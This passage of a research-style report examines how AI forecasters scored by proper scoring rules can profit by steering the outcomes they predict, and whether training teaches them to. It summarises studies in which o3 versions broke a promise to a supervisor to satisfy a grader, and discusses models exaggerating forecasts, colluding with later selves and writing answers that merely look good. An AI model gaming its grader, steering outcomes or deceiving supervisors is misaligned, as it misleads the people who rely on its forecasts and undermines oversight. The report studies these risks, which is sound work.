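Oesterheld and colleagues also found an upper limit on the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability. For a yes-or-no question it can be written as

inaccuracy ≤ influence × stake ÷ strictness.

Influence here is the slope of the response function, which is how much the true chance changes when the report changes by one point. In the theater example, the slope is 0.3.

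A predictor's stake is the difference, for a given forecast, between its score if the event happens and its score if it does not. If it forecasts an 85 percent chance that a show will sell out, its Brier penalty is about 0.02 if the show sells out and 0.72 if it does not, so its stake is 0.70. The larger the stake, the more the predictor gains from making the event more likely.

A scoring rule's strictness measures how sharply the expected score falls as the report moves away from the truth. Technically, it is the curvature of the expected score for honest reports, which is always 2 for the Brier score.

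In the theater example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.105, which equals the gap between the 85 percent forecast and the true chance of 74.5 percent. They match because the best report is the point where the gain from exaggerating slightly more (influence times stake) equals the loss from doing so (strictness times the current error).

Under the Brier score, the stake is twice the distance between the report and 50 percent, so the inaccuracy of the best report is at most half the influence. With an influence of 0.3, this limit is 15 percentage points. In simulations of yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors reached the limit for every influence up to 0.5, where it is 25 points. With stronger influence the errors shrank, because the outcome then closely follows almost any forecast.

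The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, penalizes false certainty heavily, so it reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. By the same calculation, the inaccuracy is at most about 0.22 times the influence, or 7 points in the theater example. The best report there would be about 79 percent, and the true chance would be 73 percent.

These limits apply only when the response is smooth. A treatment threshold makes the response jump, so its slope there is not finite and the formula gives no limit.

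### An accurate forecast can still have steered the outcome

Inaccuracy is also a poor measure of how far the predictor has steered. In the theater example, the best report is 10.5 points from the true chance but 15 points from the honest forecast of 70 percent. If the influence is less than 1, a report's distance from the honest forecast can be as large as its distance from the true chance divided by (1 − influence). For a given inaccuracy, that limit grows without bound as the influence approaches 1.

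Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function whose only fixed point is 80 percent. Below that point, the true chance falls by 0.97 percentage points for each point the forecast falls, so a forecast of zero brings the chance down to 2.4 percent. The expected Brier penalty is then 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80 percent.

This predictor's choice of forecast moved the chance of the event by almost 78 percentage points, yet someone who checked its record would find an error of only 2.4 points and might conclude that it was trustworthy. To detect the steering, they would have to know what would have happened after a different forecast. Hospitals face the same problem when they try to measure the effect of an alert.

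### Repairing the score for yes-or-no questions

According to the formula, if a designer could choose a scoring rule whose strictness was always much larger than its stake, the best report would always be close to the truth. The Brier score does not meet this condition, because its strictness stays the same while its stake grows with confidence.

An exponential scoring rule can limit how inaccurate the predictor's best report is. A predictor who reports probability *p* gets e^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* + 1 − *p*) points if the event happens and e^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* − *p*) points if it does not, where *K* is a number the designer chooses and a higher score is better. The stake is e^(*Kp*) and the strictness is always *K* times the stake, so the inaccuracy is at most the influence divided by *K*. With *K* = 30, the best report in the theater example is 71.4 percent and the true chance is 70.4 percent.

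Oesterheld and colleagues used rules of this kind to prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the inaccuracy as small as desired if the influence has a known upper limit. However, these rules penalize the same error very unevenly at different probabilities. With *K* = 30, a small misreport is penalized about 3.3 million times as heavily when the true probability is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. A human forecaster would find the payments absurd, and an AI system trained this way might learn to be careful with likely events and careless with unlikely ones. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness, which grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy.

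A nearly honest predictor can also still choose between honest forecasts. The exponential rule gives more points for an honest forecast of a likely event than of an unlikely one. In the bank example, the AI would therefore choose the fixed point near 90 percent and probably cause the run. If the designer wrote the rule for the event "no run" instead, the AI would choose the fixed point near 10 percent. This could be useful to a designer who knows which outcome is better, but the predictor would still be steering the outcome.

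### Why three outcomes are harder

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this fix fails for questions with three or more possible outcomes. If the designer knows only an upper limit on the prediction's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as desired.

With two outcomes, a forecast is a single number that can only go up or down, but with three, such as which of three plays will sell the most tickets, it can also move between forecasts that would earn the same expected score if honest. The proof uses a response in which misreporting in this way shifts the true probabilities toward results that earn more points. A steeper scoring rule would penalize the misreport more, but it would also increase the reward for shifting the probabilities, so the designer cannot remove the incentive to misreport.

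The proof shows that some error is unavoidable, but the error is small. With an influence of 0.3, it amounts to moving about a quarter of a percentage point from one outcome to another. The result therefore rules out a repair that works perfectly for every response function, but leaves open how good an imperfect one could be.

Under the Brier score, errors can be much larger when a question has several outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues created 1,000 random response functions for questions with five outcomes and calculated the best report for each. (They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, leaving 948.) The average straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The error was equivalent to about 10 points or more in a quarter of cases, and to 3 points or less in another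 quarter.

The size of the error depended more on the location of the fixed point than on the strength of the influence, which had a correlation of only 0.31 with error. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast strongly favored some outcomes over others, because the predictor's score then depended more on which outcome occurred.

The simulated forecasts were also very influential, with an average influence of about 0.56, nearly twice that of the theater example. That influence was randomly generated, not measured from how people respond. The simulations therefore show that large errors can occur without a specially designed response function, but not how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

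### Paying only for accuracy

Another approach is to stop rewarding the predictor for how easy the question is. This would mean grading only the error term of the Brier penalty and leaving out the uncertainty term. But the error term depends on the event's true chance, and we can observe only whether the event happened.

If the same forecast applies to many similar events, the grader can estimate the error from how often they happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a formula that is correct on average:

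estimated error term = (observed share − forecast)² − observed share × (1 − observed share) ÷ (number of events − 1).

The second part corrects for the luck that affects any observed share. Suppose the website forecasts 85 percent for each of 100 similar shows and 75 of them sell out. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed share is 0.0100, and subtracting 0.0019 for luck leaves an estimate of 0.0081. An honest forecast would score zero on average, and no other forecast could do better. Exaggerating no longer helps, because a more predictable outcome doesn't improve the score.

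This works only when an honest forecast exists and people respond to all the forecasts in the same way. It would be little use for predicting whether one bank will fail next week. It would also give the predictor no incentive to choose a safe fixed point over a dangerous one, so the forecast could still ruin the bank. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the reward for predictability differently, by scoring several predictors against each other so that an easier question helps none of them.

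Chan considers audits, in which a predictor is penalized for reporting something other than the true probability. With an ordinary Brier score, the penalty would have to be large. In the theater example, an audit penalty 5.6 times the Brier penalty for the same error would lower the best report from 85 to 71 percent. Combining the audit with a fixed reward instead would make the honest report the best one, because only the audit penalty would depend on the report. But the auditor would need some independent knowledge of the true probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

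### Scoring before anyone responds

All of these remedies change how the grader turns a result into a score, whereas a short scoring window changes which result the grader uses. Tsoy and colleagues distinguish "slow deployment", where people adapt to a forecast before the predictor is scored on it, from "rapid deployment", where the predictor is scored first and people's adaptation affects only later outcomes. Rapid deployment corresponds to a scoring window shorter than the delay before people respond.

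Suppose the website publishes its forecast an hour before the show, too late to affect that night's sales. The uncertainty term is then fixed at 0.21, so the website scores best by reporting its honest estimate of 70 percent. No special scoring rule is necessary, and the website does not need to know how strongly its readers respond.

Readers can still act on the forecast when they plan for the next show. Suppose that this time the feedback is −0.3, because people who read that the show will probably sell out do not bother trying to get tickets the following week. In the model, negative feedback pulls the chance toward the opposite of the forecast. Next week's chance is then

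0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.58.

The forecast was accurate when the website scored it, but the chance of a sellout then fell from 70 to 58 percent because people believed the forecast. Early scoring removed the predictor's incentive to steer the outcome, but the forecast still influenced it. The theater's owner would lose just as many customers as if a predictor had chosen the same forecast to drive them away.

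Positive feedback makes the influence harder to see. With feedback of 0.3, an honest forecast of 70 percent leaves next week's chance at 70 percent, so someone looking at the records would find no change. But a forecast of 50 percent would have lowered the chance to 64 percent, so the honest forecast was helping to keep it at 70 percent.

Some current systems are trained on the assumption that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn to forecast events by reinforcement learning. Their training signal comes from proper scoring rules, which are used because they make truthful reports optimal. That guarantee holds for events that have already happened, but not for forecasts that people had time to act on before scoring.

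### Later scores bring the incentive back

Early scoring removes the incentive to steer the outcome only if the predictor ignores its scores on later questions. Suppose the feedback is again 0.3 and the website scores each forecast before readers respond. But the predictor tries to do well over two weeks, counting next week's score 0.9 times as much as this week's.

This week's forecast can't change this week's result, but it can make next week's easier to predict. Next week the predictor should report the true chance, since there will be no later score to improve. Its only penalty then is the uncertainty term. The total to minimize is therefore

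(*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21 + 0.9 × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* = 0.49 + 0.3*p*.

The best first report is about 76 percent. It adds 0.0035 to this week's expected penalty, but it raises next week's chance to 72 percent, which lowers the second penalty by 0.0074. Even after discounting, the predictor gains about twice as much as it loses.

The table compares the possibilities for both kinds of feedback, using the same model:

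| Feedback | What counts toward the score | Best first report | True chance when first scored | True chance after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | One show, after people respond | 85% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| +0.3 | One show, before people respond | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| +0.3 | Two shows, each before people respond to its forecast | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| −0.3 | One show, after people respond | 59% | 61% | 61% |
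| −0.3 | One show, before people respond | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| −0.3 | Two shows, each before people respond to its forecast | 68% | 70% | 59% |

An operator could therefore close every question within an hour and still reward steering by judging the predictor on its total score over a month. The incentive to steer depends on which scores the predictor tries to improve. Giving less weight to later scores reduces this incentive but does not remove it. If next week's score counted a tenth as much as this week's, the best first report with positive feedback would be 70.6 percent. It would be exactly 70 percent only if the later score had no weight.

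A myopic predictor would meet this condition, but training may not produce one. A system could learn to optimize for later scores even if its designers graded each forecast separately, or fail to do so even if later scores counted.

### What the model leaves out

The exact figures of 85 and 76 percent depend on the theater model's assumptions of a single yes-or-no event and a linear response. Early scoring removes the incentive even without these assumptions. But with several outcomes, the later influence is harder to describe. For example, a forecast about one play could move customers between two others.

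The model also assumes at first that the predictor knows how strong the feedback is. Tsoy and colleagues also consider the case where the predictor has to learn this, as a real one would. Not knowing it at the start offers only limited protection against steering. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) presents a method that improves a model's score without estimating how people respond. The method deploys slightly different versions of the model, measures how the results change, and moves toward better scores. Under certain smoothness conditions, it converges to a point where no small change would improve the score. A predictor could therefore find an exaggerated forecast by trial and error, if it had enough data and was scored after people responded.

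Outside events would make this harder. If a star left the cast or a rival show opened, the chance of a sellout would change regardless of the website's forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds this kind of drift to the usual theory, so that outcomes depend partly on the model in use and partly on causes that vary over time. Drift can make a forecast's effect hard to see for a predictor trying to exploit it, and equally hard for an auditor trying to detect it.

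Another simplification is that readers always respond to the published number in the same way. If they learned that a forecast of 85 percent usually meant a true chance of about 75 percent, they might discount it, and the feedback would no longer be 0.3. The predictor might then exaggerate more to get the same effect. Some users would also have their own reasons to influence the result. A theater manager who wanted to advertise a full house could buy the last few seats after seeing a high forecast, and one worried about empty seats could cut prices after a low one. The website's score would then depend on the manager's plans as well as its readers' habits, and neither effect would have to be linear in the forecast.

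## Do trained predictors learn to steer?

The theater website in the last section would score best by forecasting 85 percent when the honest forecast is 70. Training wouldn't necessarily teach it to do this, because with some training methods the better score at 85 percent never influences the model. Whether it does depends on how developers use the score to adjust the model, and on whether the model's forecasts could affect the results in the training data.

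### Correcting forecasts and rewarding them

One common method compares each forecast with what happened and moves the forecast slightly toward the result. If the website forecasts 85 percent, only 74.5 percent of shows sell out, so on average the method lowers the forecast. The forecast stops falling at 70 percent, where it equals the true chance.

This method misses the best-scoring forecast because it leaves out part of the calculation. With feedback of 0.3, slightly raising the forecast *p* changes the expected Brier penalty at a rate of

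2(*p* − *q*) + 0.3 × (1 − 2*p*).

The first term is the effect of a higher forecast on the penalty if the chance of a sellout, *q*, stays the same. The second is the effect of the change in *q* that the higher forecast causes. At a forecast of 85 percent, the two terms are 0.21 and −0.21, so they cancel and the penalty is at its lowest. But the training method treats each recorded result as fixed, so it calculates only the first term, which reaches zero at 70 percent.

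Treutlein and Hudson analyze this kind of training in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A gradient measures how the score would change if the model changed slightly. A stop-gradient leaves one cause of that change out of the calculation, in this case the forecast's effect on ticket sales. Retraining the model on each season's results also leaves that effect out. A website that began at 85 percent would move to 74.5 percent after one season, then to about 71, and then close to 70.

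In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model usually tries various answers, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such methods can find the best-scoring forecast, because each attempt's score reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome. If the website tried 85 percent on enough live shows, it would get a better average score than at 70 percent, partly because the higher forecast led more people to buy tickets.

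However, this happens only if the result can respond to the forecast that training is grading. Suppose developers use records of last year's shows, from before the website existed. A model can try a forecast of 85 percent for one of those shows, but it can't sell any more tickets. Its expected penalty is 0.2325, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent, so reinforcement learning favors the honest forecast too. The table gives the forecast each method would settle on:

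| Training method | Results already known | Results respond to the forecast being graded |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecast toward the result | 70% | 70% |
| Try different forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well | 70% | 85% |

The same distinction applies to language models that learn to forecast by reinforcement learning, such as the agents in *AlphaBet*. Training on resolved questions gives them no chance to learn to steer. They would have that chance if a company published their forecasts while people could still act on them and then rewarded the models for accuracy.

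In an intermediate case, a company might retrain its model every month on newly resolved questions, some of which turned out differently because people responded to the previous version's published forecasts. The forecasts the new version makes in training can't change those outcomes, so even reinforcement learning would treat them as given. This is another form of repeated retraining, and it leads toward a fixed point if it settles down.

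### An honest forecast can still ruin a bank

In the bank run example, the newspaper's AI had fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Suppose it forecasts runs on a series of similar banks and the newspaper retrains it after each group of results. If its first forecast is 50 percent, ten rounds of retraining bring the forecast down to about 12 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, ten rounds bring it up to about 88 percent, and most of the banks then suffer runs.

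The AI's starting point decided which way it went, and each retraining only matched the forecast to the latest results. It has not learned to cause runs for the sake of its score, though the result for depositors is much the same as if it had.

Treutlein and Hudson still consider such a predictor safer than one that maximizes its score, because its predictions match its beliefs and it does not systematically favor the outcome that is easiest to predict. Developers might also be able to restrict it to cases with a single, harmless fixed point. But Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

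Some situations have no fixed point, especially when people act once a forecast crosses a threshold, as staff did in the hospital ward example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions a real case from Wisconsin public schools. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

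Farina and Perdomo proved that many common training methods still reach a kind of stability, however people respond to the predictions. Their proof covers "no-regret" methods, whose average error over time is no higher than that of the best single model on the same outcomes. Stability here means that if a forecaster picks at random from all the models such a method has produced, no single model would do better on the outcomes that follow from using this mixture.

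The comparison uses only results that occurred. It could establish that a website's forecast of 70 percent all year fitted those shows at least as well as any other constant forecast, but it would not reveal that forecasting 85 percent would have produced different results and a better score. The theorem therefore explains why ordinary training tends not to find the best-scoring forecast. It doesn't settle whether a stable mixture is useful or harmful to the people who rely on it.

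### Two predictors with the same record

Training on past events doesn't reward steering, but it also doesn't penalize a predictor that would steer if it could. Suppose one predictor always reports its estimated probability, while another reports whichever probability would score best. For last year's shows, both report 70 percent. Once readers can respond to the forecast, the first still reports 70 percent, but the second reports 85 percent.

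*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a reason to expect the first kind. Both predictors have to estimate the probability, but the second also has to calculate how its report would affect its score. That extra step never improves its results in training, so training may favor the simpler, honest predictor.

This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a strong guarantee. A policy that is simpler to describe may not be easier for a neural network to learn. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people react to forecasts, so the additional calculation may not be difficult for them. Hudson and Treutlein say that training on past data leaves open how a predictor will behave once it has influence. It might even learn to predict what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. They also distinguish the goal of making the best forecast at the time from the goal of having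 the forecast look accurate in hindsight. A system with the second goal would have a reason to make its forecast come true if it later got the chance, and past data can't be used to tell the two goals apart either.

### Selecting among short-sighted learners

A predictor scored over a short window is supposed to ignore later scores. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether very simple learners trained only on the current reward would ignore later ones.

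In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. If the other number had a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 would add about 0.25 to the learner's squared error now and reduce it by 1 in the next round. In another test, the learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gained it half a point immediately and lost it a whole point in the next round.

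Ordinary learners passed both tests, almost never giving up anything now for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often failed. Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate results, but those that happened to make their own future easier did better at the next selection, so the procedure copied them.

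A simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action, failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that its earlier cooperation had made more rewarding. This made cooperating look better than it was. A website that kept repeating an exaggerated forecast might make the same mistake, because its exaggerations would coincide with shows that earlier exaggerations had made easier to predict.

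This kind of selection is a realistic problem for a short scoring window. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of a forecaster, each serving a different city. It grades every forecast before anyone can respond, but at the end of each month it keeps the versions with the best records. A version whose forecasts made its own city more predictable would have an advantage, even though a forecast's influence on the city could not improve that forecast's own grade. If all the versions forecast the same resolved questions instead, none could make its own questions easier.

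Krueger and colleagues tried a similar solution. They kept moving the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's efforts mostly benefited others. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in some small groups with very frequent selection. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the learner predicted what users would click on and its recommendations changed their interests. There, selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the users change more and faster.

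These experiments show that grading each step separately doesn't guarantee a short-sighted learner. But they give little evidence of how often modern systems graded this way would learn to look further ahead, because the learner in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number and the researchers built an opportunity for steering into every environment.

### Language models that follow their graders

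*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models pursue high scores, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore taught the models that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

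They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the disagreement was about harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more than earlier versions did, though the trend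 was weak or uncertain in some sets.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

A forecaster that tries to maximize its grade could steer outcomes even if it never did so in training. If it could predict that a Brier score would determine its grade and that readers would respond to its forecast, it could calculate that reporting 85 percent would score best. Its record on resolved questions would still look honest, because honest forecasts score best there. Training on past events therefore gives developers less reassurance that the forecaster won't steer.

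But the o3 results don't show that a model would do this. In the coding tasks, the model only had to produce what it believed the grader wanted. To steer an outcome with its forecast, it would also have to predict how readers would respond and work out which report would exploit their response. And if it believed that the grader checked forecasts for honesty, it would report 70 percent to give the grader what it wanted.

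### How steering could spread during training

Researchers have begun to describe mathematically why such traits become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In a small simulated model, traits became more common if they tended to occur alongside high-scoring actions and rarer if they tended to occur alongside low-scoring ones, even though the reward did not depend on the traits themselves.

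In the simplest case, where training just copies successful attempts, the equation becomes

change in share = share × (1 − share) × (success rate with trait − success rate without it) ÷ average success rate.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts at coding problems. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others 50 percent. After one round of training, the share rises to about 11.8 percent. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 41 percent after 10 rounds and 81 percent after 20. Real training is more complicated, but a small advantage can still build up over many rounds.

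Whether training makes exaggerated forecasts more or less common depends on the training questions. If the questions are already resolved, an exaggerated forecast of 85 percent scores worse than one of 70 percent, so exaggeration should become rarer. Exaggeration should spread if the questions are live and forecasts influence outcomes strongly enough, because the 85 percent forecast then scores better.

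Thinking about the grader is a more general trait that a model could learn outside forecasting. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to seek reward, even if it very rarely does so at first, because the same strategy works in many settings. If so, a company that trained a forecaster only on resolved questions might still start from a general-purpose model that had learned to seek reward in coding tasks. That habit may or may not carry over to forecasting.

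### What would a direct test look like?

Krueger and colleagues did not use language models, and Højmark and colleagues did not test forecasts that could change their own outcomes. A direct test would have to use language models whose forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict.

Researchers could ask a model for the chance that a show will sell out, given that 70 percent of similar shows sold out when nobody saw a forecast. They could then vary the model's estimate of how strongly readers will respond to its forecast. If the response pulls the true chance toward the forecast, as in the theater example, the honest forecast is 70 percent however strong the response is, so an honest model would give 70 percent even if it misjudged the strength. A model that optimized its Brier score would exaggerate more as the feedback grew, forecasting 85 percent with feedback of 0.3.

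To rule out optimism about ticket sales, the researchers could repeat the test with a theater that usually sells out 30 percent of its shows. A model that steers would predict less than 30 percent, falling to 15 percent with feedback of 0.3.

Telling the model in the question how readers respond might not work, because a capable model could recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues saw models treat a stated grader preference as a trap and deliberately do the opposite. Partly for this reason, they used invented documents to change what the models believed. Researchers studying forecasts could similarly use invented documents about how strongly a website's readers respond to what it publishes.

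## Can a chain of short predictions answer a long question?

If a developer grades a predictor only on the coming month, an election three months away never counts toward its score.

Redwood Research illustrates the problem with a fictional model called Requiem, which forecasts events up to a month ahead better than the best human forecasters. In August 2032, its users ask who will win the presidential election in November. The answer is convincing, but it soon proves wrong, even about intermediate events that Requiem can normally forecast. During training, nobody could check its long-range forecasts in time, so another model graded them on how good they looked. Requiem therefore learned to write long-range forecasts that looked good, although it was largely capable of accurate ones.

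In April 2026, Redwood proposed recursive forecasting as a remedy, which replaces one long prediction with a chain of short ones. Hudson and Treutlein had suggested in 2023 that developers might chain predictions this way. A reader commenting on *higher order forecasts*, a post about human forecasting, similarly suggested approaching questions about 2050 by asking what next year's forecast will be.

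### From August to November

For the election, the chain works as follows:

1. On August 7, the model forecasts what it will say on September 7 about what it will say on October 7 about the election.
2. On September 7, it forecasts what it will say on October 7. The developer scores the August forecast by how close it came to this one.
3. On October 7, it forecasts the election itself, and the developer scores the September forecast against that.
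4. On November 7, the developer scores the October forecast against the result.

With invented figures for a candidate who wins, and squared gaps as penalties, the scores might be:

| Date | Forecast of a win | Scored against | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 50% | September's forecast of 80% | 0.09 |
| September 7 | 80% | October's forecast of 70% | 0.01 |
| October 7 | 70% | The result, a win | 0.09 |

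The model gets every score within about a month, although its August forecast is indirectly about November.

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that adjust each prediction toward the next one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. A conventional method waits for Saturday's weather before correcting either forecast. A temporal-difference method uses Tuesday's forecast to raise the forecast for days like Monday. The rule is

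V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the current prediction, V(s′) is the next one, and r is any reward that arrives between them. γ sets how much later results count, and α sets the size of each correction. In the rain example, r is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.525. If Saturday turned out dry, a conventional method with the same α would instead lower it from 0.50 to 0.45.

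Temporal-difference learning teaches a system to predict, whereas Redwood wants to get good answers from a model that can already predict but cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Redwood would explain the scoring to the model, and hopes the method might work fairly well even before any training. But the model has to believe that the developer will score it this way. If it thinks the exercise is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good.

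### Why the chain should favor honest forecasts

The argument for honesty starts with the last forecast in the chain, made in October. That forecast is scored against the election, so under a proper scoring rule the model should report the true probability. In September the model has to predict an honest October forecast, and in August an honest September one. Redwood adds that if the model could foresee a mistake in its later forecast, its later self would have a reason to avoid that mistake, provided it was as able to notice it. So the best policy at each step is to forecast the election as well as possible.

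An honest forecast should also equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this rule, known as the martingale property, to test language models. Suppose a debate in August has a 40 percent chance of raising a candidate's prospects to 80 percent and a 60 percent chance of lowering them to 30 percent. The forecast before the debate should be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent. (The penalty has to be a squared gap or something similar. If the developer penalized the plain distance between forecasts, the model would score best by reporting 30 percent, the likelier of the two later forecasts.)

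Language models often break the rule. He and colleagues compared models' confidence early and late in their written reasoning. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions the effect was small but consistent. A model that started at 80 percent would typically shift upward about 2 points more per reasoning step than one that started at 30 percent. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and received no new outside evidence as they reasoned.

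When news does arrive, models can also change their forecasts too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open models 1,613 pairs of questions and news items and found that the models' forecasts shifted less than human forecasters' did. Either tendency makes the next forecast partly predictable. Until training removed it, a model could improve its August score by predicting both the election and its own September error.

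### Errors that every step shares

Redwood distinguishes errors that enter the chain once from errors that enter at every step. If the model lacks knowledge about elections, the resulting error enters at the October forecast, and a longer chain doesn't multiply it. But a bias toward optimistic answers that adds 2 points to every forecast accumulates. If the true chance is 50 percent, the October forecast is 52 percent. The September forecast, which predicts the October one, is 54 percent, and the August forecast is 56 percent. With 12 monthly steps, the first forecast would be 74 percent.

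Under the Brier score, a constant preference of this kind adds the same amount to the forecast at each step. Redwood notes that under the logarithmic score it compounds exponentially. This is clearest for unlikely events. The logarithmic score penalizes a small absolute error more heavily near zero, but the preference still raises the forecast by a roughly constant proportion. A preference strong enough to raise small probabilities by a quarter at each step would turn a 1 percent chance into about 8 percent after ten steps.

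Training should reduce such errors, because every step reveals a gap between one forecast and the next. But a small, steady bias may be hard to detect. If ordinary news moves forecasts by about 10 points a month, a developer would need roughly 100 independent questions to clearly detect a bias of 2 points. The chain also needs a real result at the end, because a model that forecast 65 percent every month would show no gaps until the election.

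Redwood also raises the possibility that a model could collude with its later selves to make rewards easier to get. It is unsure how serious this is, since repeatedly answering one question seems a poor way to shape the world. But a model could improve its total score without affecting the world. Suppose a court ruling before September 7 will settle an election, and each result is equally likely. In a two-step chain, an honest model says 50 percent in August and then 0 or 100 percent in September, for a total penalty of 0.25. If it says 25 or 75 percent in September instead, the penalty is 0.0625 at each step, for a total of 0.125.

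The model would therefore leave out half of what it had learned to make its August forecast look better. A myopic predictor wouldn't do this, because in September it would minimize only the penalty still to come. Recursive forecasting assumes that the predictor is myopic, but scoring each step separately doesn't guarantee this.

### When August's forecast changes September's

Redwood says the method is useful when the forecast does not substantially affect how the question resolves. In its story of what can otherwise go wrong, the AI companies described earlier have informally agreed to use recursive forecasting to coordinate when they release models. They all speed up because of a six-month forecast that their competitors will, and each hopes that staying competitive will let it set standards later.

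Redwood does not examine how publication affects the intermediate scores, so this analysis goes beyond its post. If forecasts are scored within one month, a predictor gains nothing in August by steering a November election, because the election comes too late to affect the score. In a chain, however, the August forecast is scored against the September forecast, so anything that changes the September forecast within that month can change the August score.

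Even slow responses to a forecast can affect the next forecast, against which the first is scored. Suppose the August forecast will persuade some voters to stay home on election day in November. A capable model will predict this in September and adjust its forecast. The August forecast's score will then reflect an influence on voters that a short scoring window would otherwise have excluded. The same would happen with the AI companies. With invented figures, suppose a forecast of an 80 percent chance that most companies speed up leads them to cut safety testing, so that the next month's forecast is also 80 percent. The first forecast then gets a perfect score five months before the question resolves. If a forecast of 20 percent would have kept the companies cautious, it would have scored just as well, so the chain doesn't reward the model for making the safer forecast.

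The model may also have an incentive to steer. The expected penalty for the August forecast is

(August forecast − average September forecast)² + variance of the September forecast.

The second term measures how much the month's news is likely to move the forecast. In the debate example, an honest forecast of 50 percent has an expected penalty of 0.06, all of it from this term. But suppose a forecast of 90 percent would make the other candidate's donors give up, so that the debate hardly mattered and the September forecast was either 88 or 92 percent. The expected penalty would then fall to 0.0004. A model that predicted only one month ahead could therefore still lower its expected penalty by making a forecast that decides the election.

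The chain limits how much the August forecast can gain by steering. A single forecast of 50 percent, scored in November, has an expected penalty of 0.25. A chain of honest forecasts divides that total into 0.06 for August and 0.19 for the later steps. Steering in August can reduce the penalty by at most 0.06, so the incentive is weaker than with one long forecast, but it remains.

### Forecasts that lean on earlier forecasts

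The August forecast can also affect the September one without changing anything in the world, if the model remembers or rereads it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 330 questions by replaying real news from early 2026 day by day. The forecasts could not change the replayed events, so any effect of one forecast on the next came from the agents themselves.

GPT 5.5's top answer was correct for 24.8 percent of questions when the model updated its forecasts as news arrived, and for 31.2 percent when the researchers asked it each question afresh one day before the question resolved. Asking afresh also meant the model handled one question at a time, so its earlier forecasts may explain only part of the difference. In another test, Goel and colleagues started several agents with the weakest agent's forecasts. The agents improved but never reached the score for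 making no forecasts, even though they could see that their forecasts were scoring badly. Some agents also treated conclusions in their own notes as established facts.

In a chain, this habit would make bad forecasts look better. Suppose the honest August forecast is 50 percent but the model forecasts 70. If the September forecast would average 50 percent when unaffected by the August one, the gap adds 0.04 to the penalty. If the September forecast moves halfway toward the August one, it averages 60 percent and the gap adds only 0.01.

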